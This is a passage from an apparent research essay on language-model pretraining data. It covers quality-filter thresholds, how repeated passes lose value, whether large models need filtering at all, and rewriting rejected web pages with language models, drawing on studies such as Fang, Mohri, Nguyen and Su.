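where a and d are constants and b is negative, so the further b is from zero, the faster the error falls. The second number is a half-life, τ, measured in passes. After k passes over a band, its exponent shrinks to

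b × (1/2)^(k/τ).

The exponent started at −0.18 for the best tenth of the pool and −0.10 for the fourth-best tenth. After four passes, the best tenth's exponent was closer to zero than the fourth-best tenth's starting value, so a new pair from the fourth-best tenth was more useful than a fifth pass over a pair from the best tenth.

The table gives a small example of how this affects the cut-off. The starting values for the best and fourth tenths are measured values without their minus signs. The starting values for the second and third tenths are invented, as is the half-life of four passes for every band.

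| Pass | Best tenth | Second tenth | Third tenth | Fourth tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.180 | 0.150 | 0.120 | 0.100 |
| Second | 0.151 | 0.126 | 0.101 | 0.084 |
| Third | 0.127 | 0.106 | 0.085 | 0.071 |
| Fourth | 0.107 | 0.089 | 0.071 | 0.059 |
| Fifth | 0.090 | 0.075 | 0.060 | 0.050 |

Let each tenth hold 10 million pairs, and let the developer always spend the next 10 million samples on the highest number left in the table. With a budget of 20 million, that means two passes over the best tenth and nothing else. With 50 million, it means three passes over the best tenth and two over the second. With 100 million, the four bands get four, three, two and one passes. The cut-off has moved from the top 10% to the top 40%, though the pairs and their scores are the same as before. (The full law is more complicated, because mixing bands slows the decay of each.)

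The real cut-offs loosened in the same way. For recognising objects in photographs, the top 10% worked best up to about 100 million samples, the top 20% from there to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. Goyal and colleagues predicted these curves from the separate bands, and the predictions roughly matched the results when they trained models on the combinations.

The pass counts probably don't apply to text. An image–caption model learns by comparing each image with many captions, so doubling the data quadruples the number of possible comparisons. The researchers also did not know whether their constants would hold for a pool a hundred times larger. Their lower bands had the shortest half-lives, whereas FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu lost value at almost the same rate when repeated. The basic argument still applies to text, where repeated data also loses value and fresh data doesn't.

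### Ten passes over the strictest tenth

Strict filtering has continued to benefit language models even when the filtered text is repeated many times. Fang and colleagues compared DCLM with the collection it was filtered from, a reproduction of RefinedWeb about ten times as large. Ten passes over DCLM therefore use about as many training tokens as one pass over the larger collection.

Their largest models had 12.6 billion parameters and trained on 252 billion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. The table gives the average score out of 100 on 22 tasks for models trained only on DCLM.

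| Passes over DCLM text | Usual weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

At the usual weight decay, training with ten passes scored 6.1 points lower than training on fresh DCLM text. Doubling the weight decay recovered more than half of that. With this adjustment, but not without it, ten passes over about 25 billion DCLM tokens beat one pass over 252 billion RefinedWeb tokens. Ten passes with the adjustment also beat one pass over RefinedWeb at smaller compute budgets. Fang and colleagues suggest raising weight decay with the square root of the number of passes, which would roughly triple it for ten passes, but doubling worked better.

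They expect many passes over DCLM to do worse than a couple of passes over RefinedWeb if text is much scarcer than compute, which limits how far a forecaster can use this result. Their experiment made at most ten passes over the strictly filtered text, and a developer with enough compute for fifty would face a different choice. Mohri and colleagues later tested filtering with far more compute relative to the text.

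A developer can also repeat some documents more than others. Fang and colleagues built 138-billion-token training sets for 7-billion-parameter models from a 280-billion-token sample of DCLM that contained many duplicates. Using the best documents about three times each gave a score of 40.4, against 34.1 with the duplicates left in their natural proportions. Using up to five copies of the very best documents and fewer of the rest gave 41.2. When they drew on all of DCLM for the same number of training tokens, one copy of each top document did as well as any scheme that varied the number of copies, so repeating some documents more than others seems useful only when text is scarce.

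### Looser selection for larger models

The best threshold may loosen as training compute grows, even when no text is repeated. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Mizrahi et al., 2025) ranked web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions and trained over 500 models on stricter and looser selections. Keeping the top 3% of the text worked best at 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with the top 30% at 10²³ FLOP. The second figure looks like a projection, because the models behind the paper's scaling curves used at most 10²² FLOP.

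Under the Chinchilla rule, those two budgets correspond to models of about 0.9 billion and 29 billion parameters. The best share grew tenfold as compute grew a thousandfold, so it slightly more than doubled with each tenfold increase in compute.

Scarcity can't explain this. The larger of the two runs would need about 580 billion tokens, and one of the pools that Mizrahi and colleagues used holds 24 trillion. The strictest selection, the top 3% of that pool, has 720 billion tokens, which is enough for the larger run, though that count includes near-copies. The researchers' explanation is that larger models benefit more from variety.

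They measured accuracy on ten benchmarks, and in the main experiments they had selected pages for their resemblance to practice questions from those benchmarks. If looser selection gives better results even on the tests that the ranking was designed around, its advantage would probably be larger on text that the ranking doesn't favor. The figures of 3% and 30% mean little for other kinds of ranking, though, because a page in the top 3% for resembling practice questions may rank much lower for educational value.

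### Scarce text in a larger mixture

Developers seldom train on scarce text alone. They mix it with ordinary web pages, and Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, found that this allows much more repetition. In over 2,000 runs, with models of 101 million to 805 million parameters, they combined a limited amount of target text, such as German or mathematics, with plentiful general text. If the target text makes up a fraction h of the training tokens, then

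passes over the target text = h × total training tokens / unique target tokens.

The best number of passes rose with the length of training, to as many as 15 or 20. For example, a model with 539 million parameters trained on 54 billion tokens, about 100 per parameter, with 50 million tokens of German text available. It did best when German made up 1.9% of the mixture, which meant going through the German text about 20 times. Sedova and colleagues attribute this tolerance for repetition to the general text in the mixture, which keeps supplying new material and so limits overfitting.

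They also used this set-up to compare repeating the best text with lowering the quality threshold. They scored web pages with the DCLM classifier and took the top 1%, 5%, 10% or 20% as the target text, with the unfiltered pages as the general text. The top 1% held only 26 million tokens. The top 5% gave the lowest loss in short runs, but the top 10% overtook it at about 5 billion training tokens. At 30 billion, the loss was 2.33 with the top 10% and 2.80 with the top 1%.

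The gap is large, but the top 1% was unlikely to do well because it is so small. If it made up even a tenth of the mixture, the model would go through it about 115 times in 30 billion tokens. Few developers would be surprised that a hundred passes over a tiny selection work less well than training on a broader one, so the crossover between 5% and 10% is the more useful result.

Sedova and colleagues measured loss on the examples that had trained the classifier, which may also have made the strictest selection look worse. In experiments that repeated no text, Nait Saada and colleagues had found that very strict filtering can make models worse at predicting a classifier's reference set even as their benchmark scores rise.

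### What each experiment held fixed

These studies look more contradictory than they are, because they changed different things.

| Study | Held fixed | Changed | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Model size and total tokens, in the comparison with fresh text | Number of unique tokens | Loss on web text, and 19 tasks |
| Goyal and colleagues | Model size and pool of image–caption pairs | Length of training and share kept | Accuracy on image tasks |
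| Fang and colleagues | Model size and total tokens, in the main comparison | Filter, number of passes and weight decay | 22 language tasks |
| Mizrahi and colleagues | Repetition, at one pass | Compute, model size and share kept | 10 benchmarks |
| Sedova and colleagues | Amount of scarce text | Length of training, mixture and model size | Loss on the scarce kind of text |

The experiments differ most clearly in whether they fix the training length or the supply of text. Fang and colleagues fixed the length, so training made at most ten passes over the strict dataset. Goyal and colleagues fixed the supply and kept training, so repetition grew until the strict selection failed, at about 35 passes for the LAION filter. No strict filter in these experiments won at 35 passes or lost by much at two, and the results between those points depend on the details of the experiment.

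The best number of passes over the training text depends partly on model size. When Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on the same 1 billion tokens, the best number fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When they increased the unique text in proportion to model size, the best number barely changed. The warning that large models overfit sooner therefore applies to developers with a fixed supply of text, but much less to those who can collect more text for each larger model.

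The measure of success matters at least as much. In the filtering experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues, the model trained on low-perplexity C4 text had a higher loss on unfiltered web pages than the unfiltered model did, yet it scored better on the tasks. The filter would have looked like a mistake if judged only by loss. In Chai and Xiong's loss measurements at 20 tokens per parameter, repeated tokens were worth less than half as much as new ones well before the tenth pass, but Fang and colleagues still got better results from ten passes over DCLM. Their higher weight decay is part of the reason. They also measured success with question-answering and similar tasks, which the DCLM classifier favours.

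A developer who cares mainly about benchmarks can reasonably use a strict threshold and repeat the selected text up to about ten times. If the training budget would require more passes than that, lowering the threshold is likely to be better than adding passes. For a very large model, the limit should probably be fewer than ten passes.

The 2024 forecast multiplies the usable share by the gain from repetition as if the two were independent, but they are linked in any one training run. With a training budget equal to one pass over the full text, a developer who keeps 10% of the text makes ten passes over what remains, while one who keeps 40% makes two and a half. The stricter developer has then used up most of the gain from repetition, and the other has hardly begun to use it.

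## Whether large models need a quality filter

Fang and colleagues, who made at most ten passes over their filtered text, concluded that filtering will still matter as models grow. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, published in May 2026. They argued that a developer with a fixed supply of text and unlimited compute would do best with no filter. Their title refers to an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who held that methods that rely on compute tend to overtake those that rely on human knowledge.

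### Raw text against five filters

The researchers took random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from the 240-trillion-token pool that the DataComp-LM team had extracted from Common Crawl. They made five filtered versions of the smallest sample. Three each applied one type of filter (English only, the repetition rules or the stop-word rule), one applied the whole RefinedWeb recipe, and the strictest applied the DCLM-Baseline recipe, which keeps about 2% of the tokens. Each version is a subset of the raw sample, so the comparison tests whether including the rejected text helps.

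They trained models with 15 million, 80 million, 330 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and doubled the length of training from one run to the next, repeating the text whenever it ran out. For each training set they took the lowest loss from any length of training, so a filtered set was not penalized for overfitting late in training.

With a large enough model and enough training, the raw sample beat all five filtered versions, but smaller models did better with filters. Mohri and colleagues then compared raw samples of several sizes with the RefinedWeb version of each to see how the result changes with the supply of text. They defined the crossing point as the shortest training run on raw text that beats the best result from a RefinedWeb run of any length. The table gives the approximate crossing points for the 1-billion-parameter model. The last two columns are calculated from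 the number of passes.

| Raw sample | Left by the RefinedWeb recipe | Passes over the raw sample | Training tokens | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | 87 million | 1 | 0.67 billion | 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |
| 2 billion | 260 million | 3 | 6 billion | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| 10 billion | 1.3 billion | 10 | 100 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

Raw text easily outperforms filtered text in the first row, since 87 million tokens is very little for a model with a billion parameters. As the sample grows, the filtered version comes closer to being enough, and raw text needs more compute to overtake it. With 15 times as much text, overtaking it required about 150 times as much compute.

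For the model with 80 million parameters, raw text overtook RefinedWeb on the smallest sample but never on the largest. A likely reason is that the filtered version of the largest sample has about 16 tokens per parameter, close to the ratio recommended under the Chinchilla rule, so the model would gain little from worse text. With larger models, raw text overtook RefinedWeb after fewer passes.

### Random strings and shuffled words

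Mohri and colleagues also added deliberately bad text to the raw sample, using random strings in one set of experiments and documents with their words shuffled in another. Large models that trained for long enough tolerated the additions and sometimes gained from them. For example, adding shuffled documents amounting to twice the size of the 670-million-token sample lowered a 330-million-parameter model's loss on ordinary Common Crawl text.

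That advantage disappeared when the researchers measured loss only on the first token of each document. After a few words, a model can detect whether a document is shuffled and predict accordingly, but it has no such evidence before the first word, and training on shuffled documents has distorted its predictions of how documents begin. This fits the researchers' explanation that a big enough model learns good and bad text separately.

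They illustrate the explanation with a theorem about a much simpler kind of model, a linear one that can hold only a limited number of patterns, r. If the data contain ρ patterns with strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_ρ, and different kinds of text have inputs that never overlap, the lowest possible error is

σ²_(r+1) + … + σ²_ρ + noise.

The model learns the r strongest patterns and misses the rest. Suppose junk text contributes one pattern with a squared strength of 9, and useful text contributes two with squared strengths of 4 and 1. If we ignore the noise, the error on useful text is as follows.

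| Patterns the model can hold | Error after training on everything | Error after filtering out the junk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

The smallest model spends its only place on junk. The largest has room for everything, so the filter gains it nothing.

The theorem explains why large models tolerate junk, but not why they would benefit from it. Mohri and colleagues leave open whether rejected pages contain useful information, as the canal diary does, or only act as a regulariser, which keeps a model from memorising its training text. If the pages only prevent memorisation, a developer might get the same benefit from a better training method, or a larger benefit from synthetic text.

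### False statements in ordinary prose

A model can learn to recognise garbled text, but a wrong date in a well-written article gives it nothing to recognise. The researchers expect such errors to do harm, and derive a condition for when a filter would help. They treat a large model as if it predicted the next word by looking at similar passages in its training text and copying their continuations in proportion. If a fraction p of those passages continue correctly, filtering lowers the loss on that word by

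−ln(p + (1 − p) × k),

where k is the share of wrong passages that the filter keeps, divided by the share of right ones. Suppose 90% of passages about a canal give the right opening year. A filter that keeps 5% of the wrong passages and 10% of the right ones has k = 0.5 and lowers the loss by about 0.05. One that keeps 10% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones has k = 2 and raises it by about 0.1. The second case is quite possible if the errors are in fluent encyclopaedia-style articles and the truth is in amateur boating diaries.

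To estimate how common false statements are, Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages with keywords from four MMLU subjects and asked a language model whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. In medical genetics, they found an average of 2.80 supporting pages and 0.23 contradicting ones. The ratio was similar in astronomy and biology, and they found no contradicting pages for world religions. At the medical genetics ratio, p is about 0.92, so even a perfect filter would lower the loss by only about 0.08.

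This is reassuring for exam subjects with rare, technical keywords, but much less so for medical rumours or disputed politics, where people have reasons to repeat false claims. The researchers call the study very brief and accept that a model trained on everything may learn inaccuracies in some rare cases.

### The leap to the whole crawl

Developers would be filtering a collection far larger than 10 billion tokens, so Mohri and colleagues estimated how much compute raw text would need to overtake RefinedWeb for the full 240 trillion. They tried two rules for how long to train a model of a given size. One sets training at 600 tokens per parameter, a ratio they take from DeepSeek V4, and the other at four passes over the text. Under each rule, they found the largest sample on which raw text still overtook RefinedWeb at each model size, calculated the compute for that case, and extended a power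 law through the results.

Both rules gave a figure near 10³⁰ FLOP. The researchers call this high but not outlandish, comparing it with about 5 × 10²⁶ for the largest training runs and a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030.

The agreement between the two rules is weaker support than it seems, because both use the same measured crossing points and they describe very different training runs. At 10³⁰ FLOP, 600 tokens per parameter implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters making 42 passes over the pool, while four passes implies a model with about 174 trillion parameters.

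The fits are close, with R² above 0.99, but each uses at most five points, one per model size. Some of the crossing points are projections from runs that ended before raw text had overtaken filtered text. Those projections assume that loss keeps falling, though the researchers saw it rise again in some very long runs.

The full pool is 24,000 times the size of a 10-billion-token sample, and 10³⁰ FLOP is more than a billion times the compute in the last row of the table above. A power law through those two points has compute growing slightly faster than the square of the amount of text. If its exponent were off by 10%, the estimate would change by a factor of about eight, so it is better read as "far beyond present training runs" than as a particular number.

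How far beyond is also uncertain. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a 2,000-fold increase takes just under five years. Vladimir Nesov's forum post *model size scaling in 2023 2031* estimated that the largest pretraining run would use about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 and 2 × 10²⁸ in 2028. At that pace, the largest run would reach 10³⁰ around 2031. But many leading models use much less compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a statement from the AI company Anthropic that most of its 2026 models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

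The extrapolation also covers only one filter, the RefinedWeb recipe, which discards 87% of the pool, including nearly everything not in English. Raw text would overtake this recipe at 10³⁰ FLOP, but a lighter filter that removed only garbled text and the hose listing might still beat no filter. The single-rule filters lost on the smallest sample, but the researchers did not project whether they would also lose on the full pool.

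### Did the filters lose because too little text was left?

The strictest filter leaves only about 14 million tokens of the smallest sample. A model with a billion parameters would have about 70 parameters for every token, so almost any larger training set should give better results, whatever its quality.

In an appendix, Mohri and colleagues replaced the 14 million tokens with 100 million from DCLM-Baseline, slightly more than the RefinedWeb recipe leaves. Large enough models, with enough training, still did better on raw text and on the more loosely filtered sets, so the extreme shortage of tokens doesn't fully explain why DCLM-Baseline did worse. But the larger set still has less than a sixth as many tokens as the raw sample, and the experiment doesn't establish how the two would compare at equal size.

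When Villalobos and colleagues defined quality in 2024, they compared datasets of equal size. Mohri and colleagues asked whether a developer facing a shortage of text should throw away some that she already has. Filtered text could be better than raw text by the 2024 definition and still do worse in this comparison, because filtering leaves less text.

There is another reason to suspect that scarcity hurt the filtered sets more than it had to. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), whose experiments Mohri and colleagues partly followed, trained models on 200 million tokens with no limit on compute. With ordinary settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. When they raised weight decay, which limits memorisation, larger models again did better than smaller ones. The best values were 0.8 for a model with 150 million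 parameters and 3.2 for the two largest, compared with the usual 0.1.

Mohri and colleagues tried weight decay values only between 0.1 and 0.5. Most of their filtered sets were much smaller than the larger raw samples, and the smallest were well under 200 million tokens, so the large models trained on them probably needed higher values. This is an inference from two separate studies, and the models trained on raw text might have gained from higher values too. If junk such as shuffled documents lowers the loss mainly by preventing memorisation, a model with properly tuned weight decay should gain less from it. Nobody appears to have tested this.

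### Loss and exam questions

The main results are measured in loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. If a filter made this later training more effective, these experiments would not show it.

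Loss and benchmarks can also lead to different conclusions about the same filter, as Nait Saada and colleagues found. Mohri and colleagues tested their models on three benchmarks, including ARC-Easy and a test of everyday physical reasoning, and saw roughly the same trends as for loss, though much noisier. They chose easy benchmarks because their models were too small to do well on harder ones, so they left out MMLU, where filters such as DCLM and FineWeb-Edu have produced some of their largest gains.

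Under more ordinary conditions, filters still help on benchmarks. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports relative improvements of 1% to 5% over unfiltered training for models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters. The "unfiltered" text was the Pile, C4 or FineWeb, all of which other developers had already cleaned, so the result is stronger evidence for a second round of filtering than for the first. It is consistent with the view of Mohri and colleagues, who also expect filters to help when compute is limited.

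### A partial test, and a different kind of model

No full replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026. In the closest experiment, reported in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on five blends of DCLM-Baseline and the raw pool, from all filtered to all raw, and varied how often the text repeated. For the same amount of repetition, more raw text always led to a higher loss.

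The result changed when Jha and colleagues accounted for how much text the filter discards. DCLM-Baseline is more than forty times smaller than the pool, so they compared 32 passes over filtered text with a single pass over raw text. Training on raw text gave better results, even though the models used only 80 million parameters for each token and trained for about as long as the Chinchilla rule recommends. Jha and colleagues think a moderate filter with moderate repetition would probably beat both, which is more useful advice for a developer choosing a threshold today than either extreme.

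Jha and colleagues mainly studied mixture-of-experts models, which have many groups of parameters but use only a few for each token. Many recent large models work this way, but Mohri and colleagues trained only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Jha and colleagues found that a dense model with 80 million parameters could repeat its training text about eight times with little harm. Mixture-of-experts models that used the same number of parameters per token began to get worse at four repeats, and by 32 they performed worse than the dense ones. The damage rose with the total number of parameters, including those not in use.

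This probably favours looser filters, since a strict one makes a model repeat its text more often. But it also casts doubt on the extrapolation, in which raw text itself needs between four and 42 passes to outperform filtered text. According to Jha and colleagues, dense models trained on at least half raw text may also have deteriorated faster under repetition, which would push the crossing point further away.

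Sedova and colleagues give another reason for caution about small samples. Loosening the filter clearly helped with their smallest supply of scarce text, but with five or ten times as much, the loss curves for different quality bands largely overlapped. The advantage of a looser filter shrank as severe repetition became unnecessary, which agrees with the receding crossing points in the table above.

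### Copies, and text written by machines

Small random samples contain few copies, but the full pool has both the lock article and the boating club's repost, along with cookie notices that occur millions of times. A single pass over the full crawl would train the model on the most copied pages many times.

Mohri and colleagues acknowledge the difference and do not expect it to change their general conclusion. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* gives some reason to doubt this. In its experiments, repeated text made up 10% of the training set, and this repetition could waste compute. The largest model had only 344 million parameters, so the size of the effect at 10³⁰ FLOP is unknown. Still, removing copies and keeping everything else would be a kind of filtering, and nothing in the May 2026 experiments suggests that it would be a mistake.

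The pool also dates from before 2023 and probably contains little text written by language models. The researchers expect the share of such text to rise in later crawls and do not know whether it will do harm. According to their theory, a large model should easily keep obvious machine-made spam apart from other text. Fluent articles with invented facts are harder to separate because a model cannot detect the errors from the form of the text.

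### Usable by which model?

Developers still filter their training data. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) used four passes over about 570 billion high-quality tokens instead of one pass over a larger, lower-quality collection. Its larger model used roughly 3 × 10²² FLOP in that stage, tens of millions of times below the projected crossing point, so the choice is consistent with the findings of Mohri and colleagues.

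*Beam Model Technical Report* describes keeping more text by writing separate filters for different kinds of page instead of dropping the filters. The report found that the standard MassiveWeb rules would remove 80% to 88% of the tokens in its collections of web pages on science, code and mathematics. Those tokens come to about 1.8 trillion, or 13% of all the unique text in the final mixture.

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* argued in 2024 that developers set thresholds without regard to how much compute they would spend. Mohri and colleagues go further, finding that whether rejected text is useful depends on the size of the model and how long it trains. In their sample of 10 billion tokens, the RefinedWeb recipe rejects 8.7 billion. Those tokens do not help a model with 80 million parameters at any length of training that the researchers could project. The same tokens help a model with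 a billion parameters after about 100 billion training tokens, and a larger model after fewer passes.

A page is therefore usable for a model of a given size and training budget if adding it to the training set gives a better result than leaving it out. The 10% to 40% in the 2024 forecast may be reasonable for models of the 2020s, but it is not a fixed property of the web. It should rise as compute grows, though not necessarily quickly. Under the Chinchilla rule, a run large enough to use all 300 trillion tokens in the forecast would take about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, still well below the compute at which Mohri and colleagues expect raw text to give better results than filtered text.

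## Rewriting text that filters reject

A developer who is short of text can change rejected pages so that they pass, usually by having a language model rephrase them, instead of lowering the threshold. Suppose a rejected canal diary has the line "finally got thru the lock, 4 paddles not 2, took us 20 mins!!" The model might turn this into "The lock had four paddles, not two, and it took us twenty minutes to get through." This changes the form but keeps the diary's facts. If the model added that the lock opened in 1794, that claim would be made up.

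Some synthetic text is invented almost entirely, like the textbooks used to train phi-1. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with rephrasing existing web pages, using models of up to 3 billion parameters. Textbook-style text that a model had written from keywords gave a notably higher loss than ordinary web pages, while rephrased pages did about as well. When the supply of text was large, a mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds ordinary text reached the same loss as ordinary text alone 5 to 10 times faster. However, the ordinary pages were unfiltered, and a well-filtered set would be harder to beat.

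### NVIDIA's procedure for the worst pages

For Nemotron-CC, Su and colleagues rephrased pages from the lowest of their five quality levels:

1. A program cuts each page into segments of whole lines. A segment and its instructions can have at most 512 tokens, because the model tended to oversimplify longer passages. Any single line over the limit is dropped.
2. A model with 12 billion parameters receives each segment with a short prompt asking for a paraphrase in high-quality English, like the sentences on Wikipedia.
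3. A clean-up program deletes unfinished outputs and any under 50 tokens. It also strips stock openings such as "Here is a paraphrased version:".
4. The program joins the paraphrased segments of each page back together.

Paraphrasing reduced about 403 billion tokens to 336 billion, or 83% of the original count. This percentage doesn't measure how much content was kept, because a good paraphrase can be shorter than the original. Su and colleagues did not check the paraphrases for accuracy.

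Su and colleagues tested how paraphrasing low-quality pages affects training. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, one with the original pages and the other with the paraphrases. The paraphrases raised the average score over ten benchmarks from 52.5 to 54.0, but the MMLU score fell from 48.2 to 47.1. They suggest that rephrasing may have introduced false information.

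The test did not include a third model trained without these pages, so it shows that paraphrasing improves poor text but not that the paraphrased text is worth including. NVIDIA apparently left such text out of a later model. The web text listed in *Nemotron 3 Nano* includes synthetic versions of high- and medium-high-quality pages, but none of low-quality ones.

### Rewriting pages that had already passed

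Su and colleagues also applied five prompts to high-quality pages, asking for outputs such as a condensed version, a list of facts, or questions with answers. This turned 451 billion tokens into about 1.5 trillion, but it recovered no rejected text because every page had already passed the filter. The question-and-answer version, the largest of the five at 500 billion tokens, includes the original text with the questions added at the end, which means much of this "synthetic" text is the original human text.

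The extra versions were still useful. When they replaced four of eight passes over the high-quality pages, the average score rose from 55.8 to 56.7.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* extended the five prompts to medium-high-quality pages from 110 crawls and produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. These pages were also above NVIDIA's threshold. A developer with a stricter filter would have rejected some of them and could describe the same rewriting as recovering rejected text.

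Translation recovers pages that an English-only filter rejects. The same team kept the translated pages that its classifiers placed in the top two quality levels, including the overrated adverts and conversations mentioned earlier. Translation can also add text that the collection already has. If the Portuguese version of the lock article were translated into English, its wording would differ from the original's, and a program looking for near-copies could easily miss the match.

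### Rewriting compared with repetition

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Recycling the Web*, tested whether adding rewritten text is better than making more passes over filtered text. They started with pages that had passed the RefinedWeb rules and kept the top tenth according to the DCLM classifier. They also had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite every page that had passed the rules, by first identifying the page's purpose and then writing an improved version. A second classifier kept the top tenth of the rewrites. They trained one model for about four passes over the filtered pages, and another for about two passes over those pages and the selected rewrites together.

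*RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2025) uses a similar design, but its rewriter has only about 1 billion parameters. Training rewarded the rewriter for raising a page's quality score while keeping the meaning, structure and length close to the original.

*BeyondWeb* (2025), from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, compares two models. One trained twice on 10 billion tokens of good pages. The other trained once on the same pages and used rewritten versions of randomly chosen web pages for the rest of its training.

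| Study | Model parameters | Training tokens | Score with filtered text repeated | Score with rewritten text added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 1 billion | 28.8 billion | 28.9 | 29.9 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 3 billion | 55.9 billion | 36.2 | 37.5 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 7 billion | 138 billion | 42.0 | 44.5 |
| Yu and Xiong | 400 million | 28.8 billion | 19.0 | 21.7 |
| Yu and Xiong | 1.4 billion | 28.8 billion | 28.6 | 29.7 |
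| Yu and Xiong | 2.8 billion | 55.9 billion | 35.4 | 36.7 |
| *BeyondWeb* | 1 billion | 20 billion | 45.5 | 48.6 |

The first two studies report average scores across 22 tasks, rescaled so that random guessing scores zero. *BeyondWeb* reports average unadjusted accuracy across 14 tasks. Adding rewritten text improved the average score in every row.

It is less clear whether the benefit grows with model size, as Nguyen and colleagues suggest. Their 3-billion-parameter model gained 0.2 points with equal shares of original and rewritten text, and 1.3 points only after they changed the mixture to 60% original and 40% rewritten. When Yu and Xiong used Nguyen and colleagues' released rewrites, again in equal shares, the gain shrank from 1.1 points for their smallest model to 0.2 for their largest. Wikipedia-style paraphrasing, the method NVIDIA had used on its worst pages, lowered the largest model's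 score by 1.4 points.

Rewriting good pages may also be a better use of compute than rewriting poor ones. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens. Models trained only on pages that the FineWeb-Edu classifier scored 4 or 5 averaged 11.8. Replacing half of this text with tutorials rewritten from pages scoring 0 or 1 raised the average to 13.0, and using tutorials rewritten from the good pages raised it to 14.3. *BeyondWeb* reports a smaller difference, with 49.2 for rewritten good pages and 48.6 for rewritten poor ones.

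DCLM text scored 13.8 without rewriting in the tests by Niklaus and colleagues, so switching to another filter improved scores more than rewriting rejected pages did. They also warn that structured rewrites may do well partly because they resemble the benchmarks. These rewrites helped most with reading comprehension and factual knowledge, but lowered scores on HellaSwag.

### How many rejected pages get through

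In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, 82% of the selected rewrites came from pages that the DCLM classifier had rejected. That is below the 90% that choosing rewrites at random would have given, since the classifier had rejected 90% of the pool. The figure mainly shows that a rewrite's score was only weakly related to the original page's score, with a correlation of 0.18.

For forecasting, the more useful rate is the share of rejected pages that end up in the training set. The last column below is calculated assuming that every method keeps the top tenth of its rewrites, counted by page.

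| Method | Selected rewrites that came from rejected pages | Rejected pages rescued |
|---|---|---|
| Guided rewriting, Nguyen and colleagues | 82% | 9% |
| Trained rewriter, Yu and Xiong | 64% | 7% |
| Wikipedia-style paraphrase, tested by Yu and Xiong | 43% | 5% |
| Plain prompt, tested by Yu and Xiong | 31% | 3% |

Keeping only a tenth of the rewrites meant that no method could rescue more than 11% of the rejected pages. A fixed score threshold would have kept more of them. An original page needed a DCLM score of about 0.018 to be in the top tenth, while the trained rewriter's top tenth started above 0.2. Well over a tenth of the rewriter's output would therefore have passed the original threshold, though not all of that text would necessarily have helped a model.

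Rewrites of rejected pages accounted for most of the benefit in at least one test. When Yu and Xiong used only those rewrites, a 400-million-parameter model kept 77% of the gain.

### New information or readable copies?

Nguyen and colleagues argue that rewriting could double the supply of text, because rewriting matched or beat training on filtered pages from a pool twice as large. But doubling the pool raised scores by only 0.5 to 0.7 points. Rewriting raised them by 2.5 points at 7 billion parameters, so it must have provided something that more pages of the same kind did not.

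Part of that may have come from the rewriter's own knowledge. Nguyen and colleagues let Llama fill gaps in a page, and it tended to write more new content when the original was very short or a jumble, such as a product listing. Llama could turn the hose listing into an essay on choosing a hose, full of facts that were not in the listing.

In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) largely removed this outside knowledge by training each rewriter on the same 5 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu that it would later rewrite. To teach it the task, they added only 1,000 documents that a stronger model had rewritten. They then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of originals and rewrites.

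They also charged for the compute spent on rewriting:

total compute = 6ND + 4 × N_r × R × D,

where N is the number of parameters in the new model, N_r the number in the rewriter, D the number of training tokens and R the share of them that are rewritten. If the two models are the same size, a rewritten token costs 10N FLOP, compared with 6N for an original one.

Even so, the best mixture of original and rewritten text beat the best run that only repeated the originals at every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For the largest model, the best share of rewritten text rose from 13% with compute for three passes over the originals to 71% with compute for 24 passes. The rewriter had almost no information beyond what was in the originals, so readable copies can help without adding facts. However, all the originals were good pages, and on question-answering tests, repeating them without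 rewrites did better at the smaller compute budgets.

Another of their experiments suggests that outside knowledge can also enter the rewritten text. This time the rewriter was a finished model whose training had included specialist collections of mathematics and code. Training a new model only on the rewriter's versions of FineWeb-Edu roughly halved the loss on code, from 1.04 to 0.53 bits per byte. Roberts and colleagues think the new model was learning code indirectly from what the rewriter had learned.

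A faithful rewrite can therefore restore information that a strict filter removes, although it adds nothing new to the web. The number of paddles on the lock was already online, but it might have been missing from the training data of a model trained only on accepted pages.

### Where rewritten text belongs in the count

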